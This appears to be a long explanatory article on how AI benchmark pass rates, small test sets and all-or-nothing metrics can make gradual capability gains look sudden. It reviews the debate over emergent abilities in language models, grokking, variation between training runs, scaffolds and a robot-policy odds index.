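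A group of similarly difficult tasks produces an abrupt rise in the pass rate only if the chance of passing each task goes quickly from near zero to near certainty as ability improves. If that chance rises slowly, even 200 tasks of identical difficulty give a gentle curve. On METR's tasks, it seems to rise fairly quickly. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that when a model attempted the same METR task several times, the attempts all passed or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected from independent attempts. Similar difficulty alone doesn't guarantee a sharp rise. For example, *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that questions in BoolQ and HellaSwag, two older language tests, barely differ in difficulty, but the tests reveal little about a model's ability at any level.

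### Counting a handful of passes

On a test of 240 projects, one project is worth 0.42 percentage points, and the best score of October 2025 rested on only six passes. With so few, the usual textbook margin of error is unreliable. After one pass in 240 it gives a range from −0.4% to 1.2%, and no pass rate is negative. After no passes at all it gives a margin of zero, as though the testers had proved that the system could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns about this shrinkage near 0% and 100%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared several alternatives on small evaluations and recommends the Wilson interval for pass/fail data:

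(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed pass rate, n is the number of tasks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For six passes out of 240, the interval runs from just over 1.1% to just under 5.4%, so the upper end is almost five times the lower end.

In the first results, Mazeika and colleagues ranked six agents, from Manus, which passed six projects, to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which passed two. If two equally good agents had eight passes between them, chance would split the passes six to two, or more unevenly, about 29% of the time. The pass rates were therefore only weak evidence that Manus was better than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

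Even if a system had passed none of the 240 projects, it might still have been able to complete some projects like them. If its true pass rate is q, the chance that it fails all 240 is (1 − q)²⁴⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1.2%. A score of zero is therefore compatible with a system that would succeed on roughly one project in 80. In a market with a million such projects, that system could complete more than 12,000, if somebody could identify which ones.

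This uncertainty can hide early progress. Suppose one agent's true pass rate is 1% and its successor's is 2%. On 240 projects they would pass about 2.4 and 4.8 on average, and there is about a one in four chance that the successor ties or does worse. If the rates were instead 20% and 40%, the agents would pass about 48 and 96 on average, and the successor would almost never tie or do worse.

Small tests make the effect worse. If the system with a spread of 10 marks attempts 20 tasks instead of 240, the most likely numbers of passes for its seven versions are 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10 and 14. The third version, with a true pass rate of 6.7%, has a 25% chance of scoring zero. A reader of these results could easily conclude that progress began with the fourth version, although the first four gained equally.

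These calculations treat the tasks as independent, but tasks that resemble one another provide less information than their number suggests. Wan and colleagues ran each model 55 times on chains of 20 jobs, but in only 11 simulated environments. When the calculation allowed for this, the 90% interval for GPT-5.5's 72.7% ran from 45.5% to 90.9%. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of language models playing games, intervals that allowed for repeated use of the same prompts and games were typically about four times as wide as Wilson intervals. The Remote Labor Index has less of this problem because it uses 240 different projects, though two logo projects are surely more alike than a logo and a floor plan.

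### Odds and log-odds

Part of the flatness comes from the percentage scale, which squeezes differences together near 0% and 100%. Going from 1% to 2% doubles the number of successes, but the change is barely visible on a chart from 0 to 100.

The odds of passing are the pass rate divided by the fail rate, so a pass rate of 20% gives odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Odds have no upper limit, and their natural logarithm, the log-odds, has no upper or lower limit. A pass rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, lower rates have negative log-odds, and higher rates have positive log-odds. The table converts the pass rates from the example with a spread of 10.

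| Average quality | Pass rate | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0.6% | 0.006 | −5.08 |
| 40 | 2.3% | 0.023 | −3.76 |
| 45 | 6.7% | 0.072 | −2.64 |
| 50 | 15.9% | 0.19 | −1.67 |
| 55 | 30.9% | 0.45 | −0.81 |
| 60 | 50.0% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 65 | 69.1% | 2.24 | 0.81 |

Plotting the odds of passing makes the series look even more abrupt, because the last increase is larger than all the earlier ones together. Plotting log-odds makes it nearly straight. The successive gains are 1.32, 1.12, 0.97, 0.86, 0.81 and 0.81, so progress appears slightly faster at the start than at the end. The gains would be equal if quality followed the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails than the normal distribution. Log-odds also straighten the pass rate for tasks in which a chain of steps must all succeed. With 20 steps, as the success rate on each step rises from 80% to 85%, 90%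 and 95%, the pass rate goes from 1% to 4%, 12% and 36%, and the log-odds rise by 1.24, 1.23 and 1.40.

Wan and colleagues found that the gap between their best and worst models grew from 20 percentage points on single jobs to 29 points on chains of 20, then checked the result in log-odds. Measured that way, the gap shrank from 2.1 to 1.2. Nearly every model scored around 90% or higher on the single jobs, so the 100% limit had compressed the differences between their percentage scores.

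The log-odds scale magnifies noise near the floor along with progress, which matters when extrapolating from it. The interval around six passes out of 240 covers 1.6 units of log-odds, while the interval around 99 passes covers 0.5. A score of zero has no log-odds because the logarithm of zero is undefined, and changing the scale can't recover information the test didn't collect.

### Working backwards from the curve

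All of these calculations start from smooth improvement and produce a curve that looks abrupt, but an abrupt curve doesn't imply that the improvement was smooth. The threshold formula can be inverted to give an average quality for any pass rate. It therefore fits every possible series, including one in which the system really does leap, so a good fit is not evidence of gradual improvement. For example, if a score stays at 2.3% for five versions and then reaches 50%, the formula gives an average that doesn't change and then rises by two spreads.

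The pass rate also depends only on (m − b) / s, so it can't show which of the three has changed. If the system's average stays at 50 marks and its spread at 10 while the bar drops from 75 to 45 in steps of 5, the pass rates are the same as in the odds table, rising from 0.6% to 69.1%, but the judges have become more lenient and the system hasn't improved. When the average is below the bar, a larger spread also raises the pass rate.

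Time horizons, METR's measure of the length of task that an AI can complete, raise a similar problem. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord withdrew the earlier suggestion of a constant failure rate and concluded that agents become less likely to fail as they progress through a task. Ruiqi Zhao shows that a curve of pass rates against task length can't establish this. If tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, the same curve can come from failure rates that rise, stay constant or fall within each task. Running each task repeatedly can help distinguish these possibilities, but only under further assumptions.

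Alpay and Alakkad prove that a jump in a thresholded score doesn't imply a jump in the underlying quantity, but they don't claim that every jump is an illusion. It is easy to construct a real one. Suppose 240 projects each require a particular skill, and the work is worthless without it and excellent with it. If successive versions of a system acquire enough skills to pass 1, 5, 16, 38, 74, 120 and 166 projects, the pass rates are almost the same as in the example with a spread of 10, but no project improved gradually. Only the failed work would differ. Just before the steep part of the curve, many of the gradually improving system's failures would be near misses, such as floor plans with one wall out of place, while the other system's failures would be worthless.

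## The argument that sudden abilities are produced by the metric

Years before anyone scored AI on freelance projects, language model researchers were arguing over whether sudden jumps in scores reflected hidden gradual progress or a real leap. On some tasks, scores stayed flat as models grew and then climbed steeply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of examples and called the abilities emergent because small models lacked them, large ones had them, and nobody could have predicted them by extending the small models' trend.

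### Flat lines that turn upward

Many of the examples use few-shot prompting, in which the researcher shows the model a few solved problems and then a new one, without further training. One arithmetic test consists of three-digit additions and subtractions and two-digit multiplications. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on it at every size below 13 billion parameters and clearly above chance at 13 billion. Google's LaMDA first scored above chance at 68 billion. On Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at 175 billion parameters, its largest size, and Google's PaLM did better than guessing only at 540 billion.

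Word in Context also best illustrates why Wei and colleagues thought the jumps unpredictable. GPT-3's developers saw that size wasn't helping, so they suspected the model's design or training objective and suggested trying a different kind of model. PaLM then succeeded without those major design changes, mostly because it was larger. Nobody could tell from the earlier flat scores whether the ability was one model size away or out of reach. Pre-training also doesn't set these tasks explicitly, so there is no list of the abilities a larger model might gain.

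The arithmetic test comes from BIG-bench, a collection of 204 tasks. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), 450 researchers compiled it. They measured suddenness with a score called breakthroughness, which divides a model family's total gain on a task by the typical gain from one model size to the next.

Wei and colleagues knew that the scoring might be partly responsible. Many of the tasks used exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. So they also looked at cross-entropy loss, which falls as a model assigns more probability to the right answer. On six BIG-bench tasks where LaMDA's scores jumped, the loss was already improving at model sizes where the ordinary scores were still at chance.

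They nevertheless doubted that scoring was the whole explanation. Jumps also occurred on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer to be exactly right. On three tasks that require written answers, the jump remained when they switched to metrics that give partial credit. The multiple-choice results also show that a falling loss on the right answer doesn't always mean that the model is getting closer to choosing it. As LaMDA grew, it gave more probability to the wrong options as well as to the right one, and accuracy rose only at the size where those probabilities began to diverge.

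### Smooth errors and an all-or-nothing score

A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the choice of metric produces many of these jumps. They proposed that a model's error rate on each token falls smoothly as the model grows, but a harsh metric makes the improvement look sudden. As a secondary cause, they pointed to test sets that were often too small to catch the small models' rare successes.

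Their argument starts from the loss per token, which earlier studies had found to fall along a smooth curve over an enormous range of model sizes. For illustration they assume that

loss = (N / c)^α

where N is the number of parameters, and c and α are constants, with α negative so that the loss falls as N rises. The loss is also minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right token, so the chance of getting one token right is

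p = exp(−loss)

If an answer has k tokens, each right with probability p, and all of them must be right, the chance of full marks is about pᵏ, the same formula as for a chain of steps. If the metric counts wrong tokens instead, the average count is about k(1 − p), which is proportional to the error rate per token.

The table applies this to answers of five tokens. The model sizes are invented. Each model is four times as large as the one before and has half the loss.

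| Parameters | Chance of getting one token right | Average tokens right, out of five | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 20% | 1.0 | 0.03% |
| 0.4 billion | 45% | 2.2 | 1.8% |
| 1.6 billion | 67% | 3.4 | 13.5% |
| 6.4 billion | 82% | 4.1 | 36.8% |
| 25.6 billion | 90% | 4.5 | 60.7% |
| 102.4 billion | 95% | 4.8 | 77.9% |

Between the first model and the second, the average number of correct tokens more than doubles, but the exact-match score rises by less than two percentage points. On a test of 50 questions, the first model would almost certainly score zero, and the second would score zero about 40% of the time. In this example, per-token accuracy improves most before the third model, but someone who plotted only exact match might conclude that learning began with the third model.

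The same thing can happen on a single question. For example, 7,512 + 4,926 is 12,438, and we can treat each digit as one token. The token edit distance is the fewest tokens you must add, delete or replace to turn the model's answer into the right one. Five successive models might answer like this.

| Model's answer | Exact match | Digits right | Token edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,902 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
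| 12,907 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 12,471 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 12,418 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 12,438 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

By exact match, four models can't add and the fifth can. By edit distance, each model improves on the last by one digit.

The model makes three predictions that Schaeffer and colleagues could check. With a gentler metric, the jumps should disappear even though the outputs stay the same. With many more test questions, small models should score low but above zero, even under exact match. Each additional token in the answer should lower the exact-match score by a roughly constant factor and increase the edit distance by a roughly constant amount.

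### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested this argument on the GPT-3 family, which outsiders could query. Four models, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five tokens showed the familiar flat stretch and steep rise. When the same outputs were scored by token edit distance, the improvement looked much more gradual. With extra test questions, every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer in about the way the formula predicts. This result is harder to dismiss than the smoother curves, because the prediction came from the formula and not from a choice of metric.

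Four models give little evidence about whether a curve is smooth. The largest is 26 times the size of the next, and no experiment on this family could show what happens between those sizes. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) also finds that the edit-distance curves are more irregular than Schaeffer and colleagues' description suggests.

Berti and colleagues also object that edit distance ignores the size of an error. The sum of 4,237 and 5,487 is 9,724, and a model that answers 2,724 is wrong by 7,000 but has only one wrong token. That would be a serious fault in a test of arithmetic, but it matters less here because Schaeffer and colleagues needed a metric that follows the error rate per token, which edit distance does.

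The other complaint concerns the extra test questions that Schaeffer and colleagues used to show that small models score above zero. They plotted accuracy on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much room as one from 10% to 100%. Berti and colleagues object that accuracy on the longer answers still went from under 10% to nearly 100%, which they call a significant jump. They are right about the rise, but the formula predicts a steep rise under exact match. The extra questions removed the flat stretch at zero, which had made it look as if the small models couldn't do the task at all.

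Berti and colleagues also report figures from work by Deep Ganguli and colleagues that allow a rough check. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If every answer had three independent digits, these scores would imply that the models got about 22%, 43% and 93% of digits right. Each doubling in size added about 6 percentage points to exact-match accuracy over the first interval and 19 over the second, while the implied gains in digit accuracy were about 19 points and then 13. Digit accuracy could therefore have been rising quickly all along, and even slowing down. However, the calculation assumes that digits are independent, and it can't rule out a sudden change somewhere between 13 and 175 billion parameters.

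### The survey of BIG-bench

Outsiders couldn't query most of the other models with reported jumps, so Schaeffer and colleagues turned to published results. They reasoned that if jumps came from the models, a task that shows a jump should show it under any reasonable metric. They calculated the breakthroughness score across BIG-bench's tasks and found possible jumps under at most five of its 39 preferred metrics. They then used Wei's list, *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, which includes 67 BIG-bench tasks. More than 92% of the BIG-bench cases appeared under one of two metrics, exact match or multiple-choice grade.

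Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the right option its highest probability, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a question has two options, and successive models give the right one a probability of 30%, 40%, 49% and 51%. Their grades are 0, 0, 0 and 1. The Brier score, which for two options is the square of the probability given to the wrong one, falls smoothly from 0.49 to 0.36, 0.26 and 0.24.

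The 92% is weaker evidence than it looks, because if most BIG-bench tasks use those two metrics, most jumps will fall under them whatever the cause. The breakthroughness result depends on a high cut-off. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a case as emergent only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get a breakthroughness of only 8.5 (the total gain of 85 points divided by the median step of 10), though many people would call that a jump. The list of hand-picked cases doesn't depend on the cut-off, but it depends on judgement, since Wei and colleagues had no exact rule for when a score counts as near chance.

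A more direct test is to score the same model on the same task in two ways. LaMDA's outputs were available, so Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which its score jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric and rescored them with the Brier score. The jumps disappeared. But Berti and colleagues count only three such tasks, and on one of them, a set of Swahili proverbs, they see no jump under the original metric either.

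Chance could also produce some of the reported jumps. Schaeffer and colleagues count at least 220 tasks in BIG-bench, about 40 metrics and about ten model families. They estimate around a million combinations, although these figures multiply to nearer 90,000. Either way, anyone who searches that many curves for sudden rises will find some that are only noise.

### Making jumps on purpose

For their last test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create emergent abilities in computer vision, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress photographs and then rebuild them. As the networks grew, the average error in the rebuilt pictures fell smoothly. The researchers then defined a metric that counts the share of pictures with an error below a fixed cut-off. For some cut-offs, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply, much like the published curves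 for language models.

They did something similar with networks that read handwritten characters. The share of characters that a network identified correctly rose steadily with its size. When they gave credit only for getting every character in a group right, the same networks appeared to acquire the ability suddenly, and the effect was stronger for larger groups.

These experiments show that a metric alone can produce a convincing jump. They don't establish that metrics caused the jumps in language models, because the researchers picked the cut-offs and group sizes that gave the desired shape.

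### From "wholly" to "some"

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) made a weaker claim in its final version than in its April preprint. The preprint called the choice of metric "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities", while the final version called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions warn readers not to conclude that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and the final one acknowledges that some may really appear abruptly. The headline of Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), did not include this qualification. In December, Schaeffer and colleagues received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference.

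The final wording fits the evidence, which is good for arithmetic in GPT-3 and suggestive for a couple of LaMDA tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues could not run their own tests on PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, whose jumps Wei and colleagues had also reported, because those models were private. The general lesson about metrics has held up better than the word "mirage". Rescoring with a continuous metric is now a standard check, and Zhilin Zhao puts it first in a list of checks to run before claiming emergence. The list also includes varying the prompts, removing the worked examples from them, and looking inside the model for signs of progress before the visible jump.

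A jump that still appears under a continuous metric is harder to attribute to the metric. Alpay and Alakkad prove that if the underlying quantity changes in small enough steps, a continuous score of it also changes in small steps. A large step in such a score therefore means that the underlying quantity also took a large step, at least between the two models compared. Researchers have since reported jumps under continuous metrics.

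Schaeffer and colleagues also note that the best metric arguably depends on what people prefer, and that they knew of no study of whether human judgement itself has a threshold. This gap matters for acceptance scores because people decide them. Schaeffer and colleagues used metrics that a computer could apply, so they could rescore the same outputs with a different metric. But the verdict on the engagement ring with the crude prongs came from people imagining a client. That verdict doesn't show how close the ring came to acceptance, and a simple count of wrong tokens wouldn't either.

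### What users need, and what anyone predicted

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, accepts that performance on some tasks improves smoothly under another metric but argues that the jumps still matter. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but Wei thinks giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and would not help show whether the model can add. Exact match is often what people care about, and researchers optimise whatever their benchmarks reward.

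That is a strong reply for anyone who has to use the answer, since a bookkeeper can't do much with a total that has four digits out of five right. But it doesn't settle what happened inside the model, which is what Schaeffer and colleagues had asked. Exact match can be the right measure of usefulness and still be a poor guide to how fast a model is improving.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) uses the example of an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height of the athlete's jump rises gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. The post accepts that many reported jumps in ability are like this, but its author doubts that the comparison settles the matter for tasks with several steps. Predicting when a model will complete such a task requires knowing the steps and how well the model does each one, and people often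 can't break real work into steps before somebody has solved it. Addition is already divided into digits, but the testers of the Remote Labor Index tried to list the requirements for each project and gave up.

Wei's other objection is that smooth metrics may explain jumps only in hindsight. A smooth substitute for exact match would be very valuable if it let people forecast the jump from small models, but Wei had seen no substantial evidence of that when writing the reply in 2023. Wei and colleagues had the smooth loss curves for BIG-bench and still couldn't predict the model size at which scores would rise sharply. Wei contrasts this with GPT-4, whose developers could predict its loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. For some abilities, Wei says, even results from a model trained with half the computing power don't show that a jump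 is coming.

The substitutes were not always smooth, either. On a BIG-bench task that involves converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss has a sharp bend that Wei considers hard to predict. Wei also gives examples in which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. The simple model can't produce that shape, because if the chance of getting each token right only rises with size, the chance of getting them all right can only rise too.

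In the LessWrong thread *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage*, one commenter presses the point about hindsight further, observing that researchers chose accuracy before they knew what the curves would look like, while edit distance came in afterwards to explain the curves away. With enough metrics to choose from, somebody can always find one that makes a known curve smooth. A defender answers that partial credit is a natural idea people might well have had anyway, and predicts that edit distance and the Brier score will continue to show smooth progress on most benchmarks. The critic then asks what such measures have successfully predicted so far.

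Someone could have settled most of the argument by choosing the smooth metric in advance, measuring it only on small models, and predicting the model size at which exact-match scores would rise sharply. Schaeffer and colleagues did none of this, because all their language models already existed and the jumps had already appeared. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, similarly complained to Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. Sanmi Koyejo, the paper's senior author, told the magazine that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for".

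Their formula can be used to try to forecast a model's score. In the invented family, a researcher who had trained only the first three models would see the loss halve from 1.6 to 0.8 to 0.4. If the trend continued, the next model would have a loss of 0.2 and score 37% on five-token answers. But the forecast assumes that errors on different tokens are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is false. In the APIFlow-Bench experiment, the same assumption led to large underestimates of the agents' performance, so a forecaster who relied on it would have expected the rise too late.

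## Evidence that some jumps are in the system itself

If scoring alone produces a jump, the same outputs should improve smoothly under a continuous metric, many failures just before the rise should be near misses, and a second model trained the same way should get about the same score. Evidence for a jump in the system itself has to contradict at least one of these expectations.

A claim that a system has jumped also has to specify what is changing. Zhilin Zhao defines an ability by a series of models, a set of tasks and a scoring rule. Researchers can order the series by model size, training time or amount of data, and a curve that is smooth in one ordering may be abrupt in another. Much of the evidence for real jumps comes from small networks or from the training of a single model, so it shows that jumps can happen but not how often they happen between commercial releases.

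### A tipping point under continuous metrics

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 language models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved copies of the three main models throughout training, tested them on 12 benchmarks, and plotted the scores against pre-training loss instead of size. Copies with the same loss had about the same scores whatever their size, so loss was a good measure of how much a model had learned.

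On eight benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, and then scores climbed. A loss of 2.2 is roughly that of a model that gives the actual next token an 11% probability. The four benchmarks were MMLU and C-Eval, which are collections of exam questions in English and Chinese, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school mathematics problems.

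Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval, whose questions have four options, with two continuous metrics. The correct-choice probability is the probability that the model gives to the right option. The Brier score for one question is

Brier score = Σ (y − p)²

where the sum runs over the options, p is the probability the model gives to an option, and y is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. Lower is better. A model that gives the right option 70% and the others 10% each scores 0.12. One that gives every option 25% scores 0.75, and one that puts 70% on a wrong option and 10% on each of the others scores 1.32. (With two options, this version gives twice the figures in the earlier LaMDA example, which counted only one of two equal terms.)

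Both metrics showed the tipping point at about the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but Du and colleagues argue that this was not progress on the task. Suppose a model knows nothing and always puts 70% on option A. If each letter is right equally often, its average Brier score is 1.02. If it learns to spread its probability evenly, the score improves to 0.75, although its average correct-choice probability is still 25%. In the experiment, the Brier score was no better than 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found with the Brier score could also be of this kind.

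With continuous metrics, performance still stayed flat at first and then climbed, but the climb was gradual. Du and colleagues therefore found a point where learning starts to show, which is a weaker finding than a sudden leap to competence. They also applied the continuous metrics only to the two multiple-choice benchmarks. A model must learn to answer with one of four letters before its scores can reflect its knowledge, so part of the flat stretch may come from the answer format. The mathematics problems don't use that format, but they were scored only by exact match.

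The 2.2 figure also doesn't carry over to other companies' models, because the loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides text into tokens. Berti and colleagues cite work in which two models with matching losses differed greatly on later tasks once the type of text changed. They also describe an experiment in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into web text. Models abruptly began to learn the biographies as model size or the share of biographies increased, and the jump was visible in the loss itself.

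### Slow learning behind a sudden score

A jump can also happen while a single network is training. In grokking, a network memorises its training examples early and learns the general rule much later, often suddenly. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied a small network that learned to add on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 50 gives 37. There are 12,769 possible sums, and the network trained on 30% of them. It soon got all the training sums right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%.

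A continuous metric doesn't remove this jump, because the loss on unseen sums also stays high for a long time and then falls sharply. Nanda and colleagues worked out how the trained network adds. It treats each number as an angle. Turning a pointer through the angle for 100 and then the angle for 50 leaves it at the angle for 37, because a full turn changes nothing. The network does this at five speeds of rotation, or frequencies, and combines the results, which makes the right answer stand out. Accuracy fell to chance when the researchers deleted those five frequencies, but performance improved slightly when they deleted the other 95% of frequencies.

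They could then measure how far this method had developed at each stage of training. The restricted loss tests how well the network does using only the five frequencies, and the excluded loss tests how well it does without them. Both changed steadily before the score on unseen sums did. The network first memorised the training sums, then gradually built the rotation method while still relying on memorised answers. Finally, weight decay, a training rule that shrinks weights the network doesn't need, removed the memorised answers. The score on unseen sums jumped only in this last stage, after the network had learned the method.

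*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a problem where partial knowledge doesn't improve accuracy. A network sees a string of, for example, 50 bits and must report whether the number of 1s in three secret positions is odd or even. There are 19,600 possible sets of three positions, and a network that has identified only two of the correct positions is no more accurate than chance. Most of the networks made no visible progress for a long time, and then their errors fell quickly.

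The evidence suggests that the networks were not just trying sets at random until they hit the right one. Random search would have made some runs succeed very early, but none of a million runs did. The time to success also depended mostly on the random starting weights, and hardly at all on which examples the network saw. Barak and colleagues prove that, in simplified networks, training strengthens the right solution throughout, even though the network gets at least 49% of strings wrong for nearly all of the time before success. Scoring the answers differently would reveal little of this progress, because the loss is flat as well.

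So a score can jump under every reasonable metric while the learning behind it is gradual. For the network's users, the change is real and sudden. A forecaster could in principle predict it by examining the network's internal workings, but would have to know what to measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI, notes that researchers usually derive such measures from the finished network and then apply them to earlier stages, so the measures rely on hindsight, as critics said of edit distance. The review also reports, however, that Varma and colleagues explained grokking as a competition between memorised answers and a more efficient general method, and correctly predicted from this that a network could lose the general method again.

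It is unclear how much of this applies to large language models. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) points out that researchers have observed grokking on only a limited number of classification tasks. Berti and colleagues cite a later experiment that produced grokking on questions that require several steps of reasoning about real-world facts. Du and colleagues suggest that a language model could fully fit some patterns, such as addition, long before it has learned its training text as a whole.

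### Identical training runs with different results

Training involves chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples come in random order. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites a study in which changing one starting weight by about 0.0000000001 had as much effect as starting again with completely new weights.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks of several sizes to add numbers, with 200 networks at each size that differed only by chance elements. The training numbers had up to 35 digits and the test numbers had 40. At many sizes, the networks fell into two groups, those that could add the longer numbers and those that couldn't. The share that could rose gradually as the networks grew.

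The invented example in the table shows how this affects a trend. A run scores 85% if it learns the skill and 5% if it doesn't.

| Model size | Runs that learn the skill | Average score | Most common score | One run at each size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 13% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 40% | 37% | 5% | 85% |
| 4 | 55% | 49% | 85% | 5% |
| 5 | 70% | 61% | 85% | 85% |

The average rises by 12 points at every step, although no run scores near 37% or 49%. The most common score jumps at the fourth size. A developer who does only one run at each size might see a large gain at the third size, a large drop at the fourth and a recovery at the fifth.

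To check whether the two groups were an artifact of the metric, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token in each answer. The networks still fell into two groups. In the addition task, this split appeared abruptly once networks had three layers or two attention heads (the parts that relate one token to another), a smaller size than the one at which most networks succeeded. A jump in a single series of models may therefore come well after the size at which the skill first becomes learnable.

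Zhao and colleagues made 80 copies of a language model with about half a billion parameters, reset the last part of each, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored near zero and the others scored at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Most of this split came from whether a copy had learned the answer format, since copies near zero weren't giving valid answers. When MMLU exceeded 20%, all 80 copies did about as well as guessing or better, and a model three times the size did so at 10%.

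These are small models, and nobody has trained a leading commercial model 80 times to see whether its skills vary in the same way. A broad test would probably hide much of any such variation. If one training run left a large model unable to edit audio, its score on 240 varied freelance projects would fall by a few projects, unless many of them needed that skill.

### New tools and larger budgets

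The model can also stay the same while the system around it changes. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Lu and colleagues tested four families of language models on 22 tasks. Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did only slightly better than guessing on all but two tasks. The weights were the same with and without the examples, so the difference came from a few lines of text in the prompt.

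A new tool, a critic or a larger budget can also suddenly raise the score on many tasks. An employer benefits from this just as from a better model, but such a rise is no reason to expect another of the same size from the next model.

The visible effect of such a change also depends on how good the model already is. Suppose a tool adds 1 to the log-odds of passing on every task. A system that passes 2.5% of tasks would then pass 6.5%, and one that passes 20% would pass about 40%. Testers who tried the tool with an early model might decide that it hardly helped, and then credit the next model with nearly all of the rise, even though the tool caused part of it.

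Separating the model's effect from the scaffold's takes four tests, with the old and new models each run in the old and new scaffolds. The old model might pass 8% of tasks in the old scaffold and 15% in the new one, while the new model passes 22% and 37%. Changing only the scaffold adds 7 points, changing only the model adds 14, and changing both adds 29, more than the sum of 21. The gains do add up in log-odds, where the scaffold contributes 0.7 and the model 1.2. The Remote Labor Index has published only some of these four pass rates for any pair of models, so its rise can't be divided this way.

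### Robot skill measured in odds

Reporting odds instead of pass rates removes some of the compression that makes gains at low pass rates look small. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) does this for robot policies, the programs that decide how a robot moves. Playground, which also offers to evaluate developers' models, compiles an index in which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of outscoring another policy on the same benchmark. Scores are relative to π0, the best policy in the index in October 2024.

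In the year to August 2026, the leader's odds against π0 rose by a factor of 2.4, or about 150 points. In the next three months they rose by a factor of more than nine, or about 380 points. Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra added 281 of those points within eight days in November, raising the odds from about 20:1 to 104:1. Policies built specifically for robots kept to the slower trend. The year used for comparison was also unusually slow, since the two-year trend of doubling every five months would have given a fivefold rise by August.

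A policy can have very high odds of beating a rival while completing only slightly more tasks. If one policy completes 62% of tasks on every benchmark and another completes 60%, the first wins every comparison. Playground also reports a more direct measure, the share of tasks on five benchmarks that the best policy completes at least 80% of the time. This share rose from 17% to 25% in the year and from 25% to 43% in the three months. In log-odds, the monthly rise was nearly seven times as fast in the three months, so the acceleration doesn't depend on the rating system. However, the 80% cut-off is itself a pass mark and could have made the rise steeper.

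Playground believes that AI companies have begun training their models specifically to control robots. Language models control robots by writing code, and among the 21 in the index, those with better coding scores usually rated higher. GPT-6.2 Astra rated 382 points higher than its coding scores would predict, based on earlier models, and Fable 5.2 rated 190 points higher. Playground acknowledges that it can't identify the cause from its public results. Training for robots could explain the gaps, but so could better scaffolds.

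The index also depends on which results are available. It doesn't rate every policy on every benchmark, and GPT-6.2 Sol's rating is based on only one. In *RoboArena* (2025), an academic project, seven universities ran 612 head-to-head comparisons between seven policies. The project then checked the resulting ranking against a full test of every policy on every task, which is a good model for checking a compiled index. There are few other rankings to compare the index with. *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?* reports that there are many robot benchmarks but few rankings that are kept up to date.

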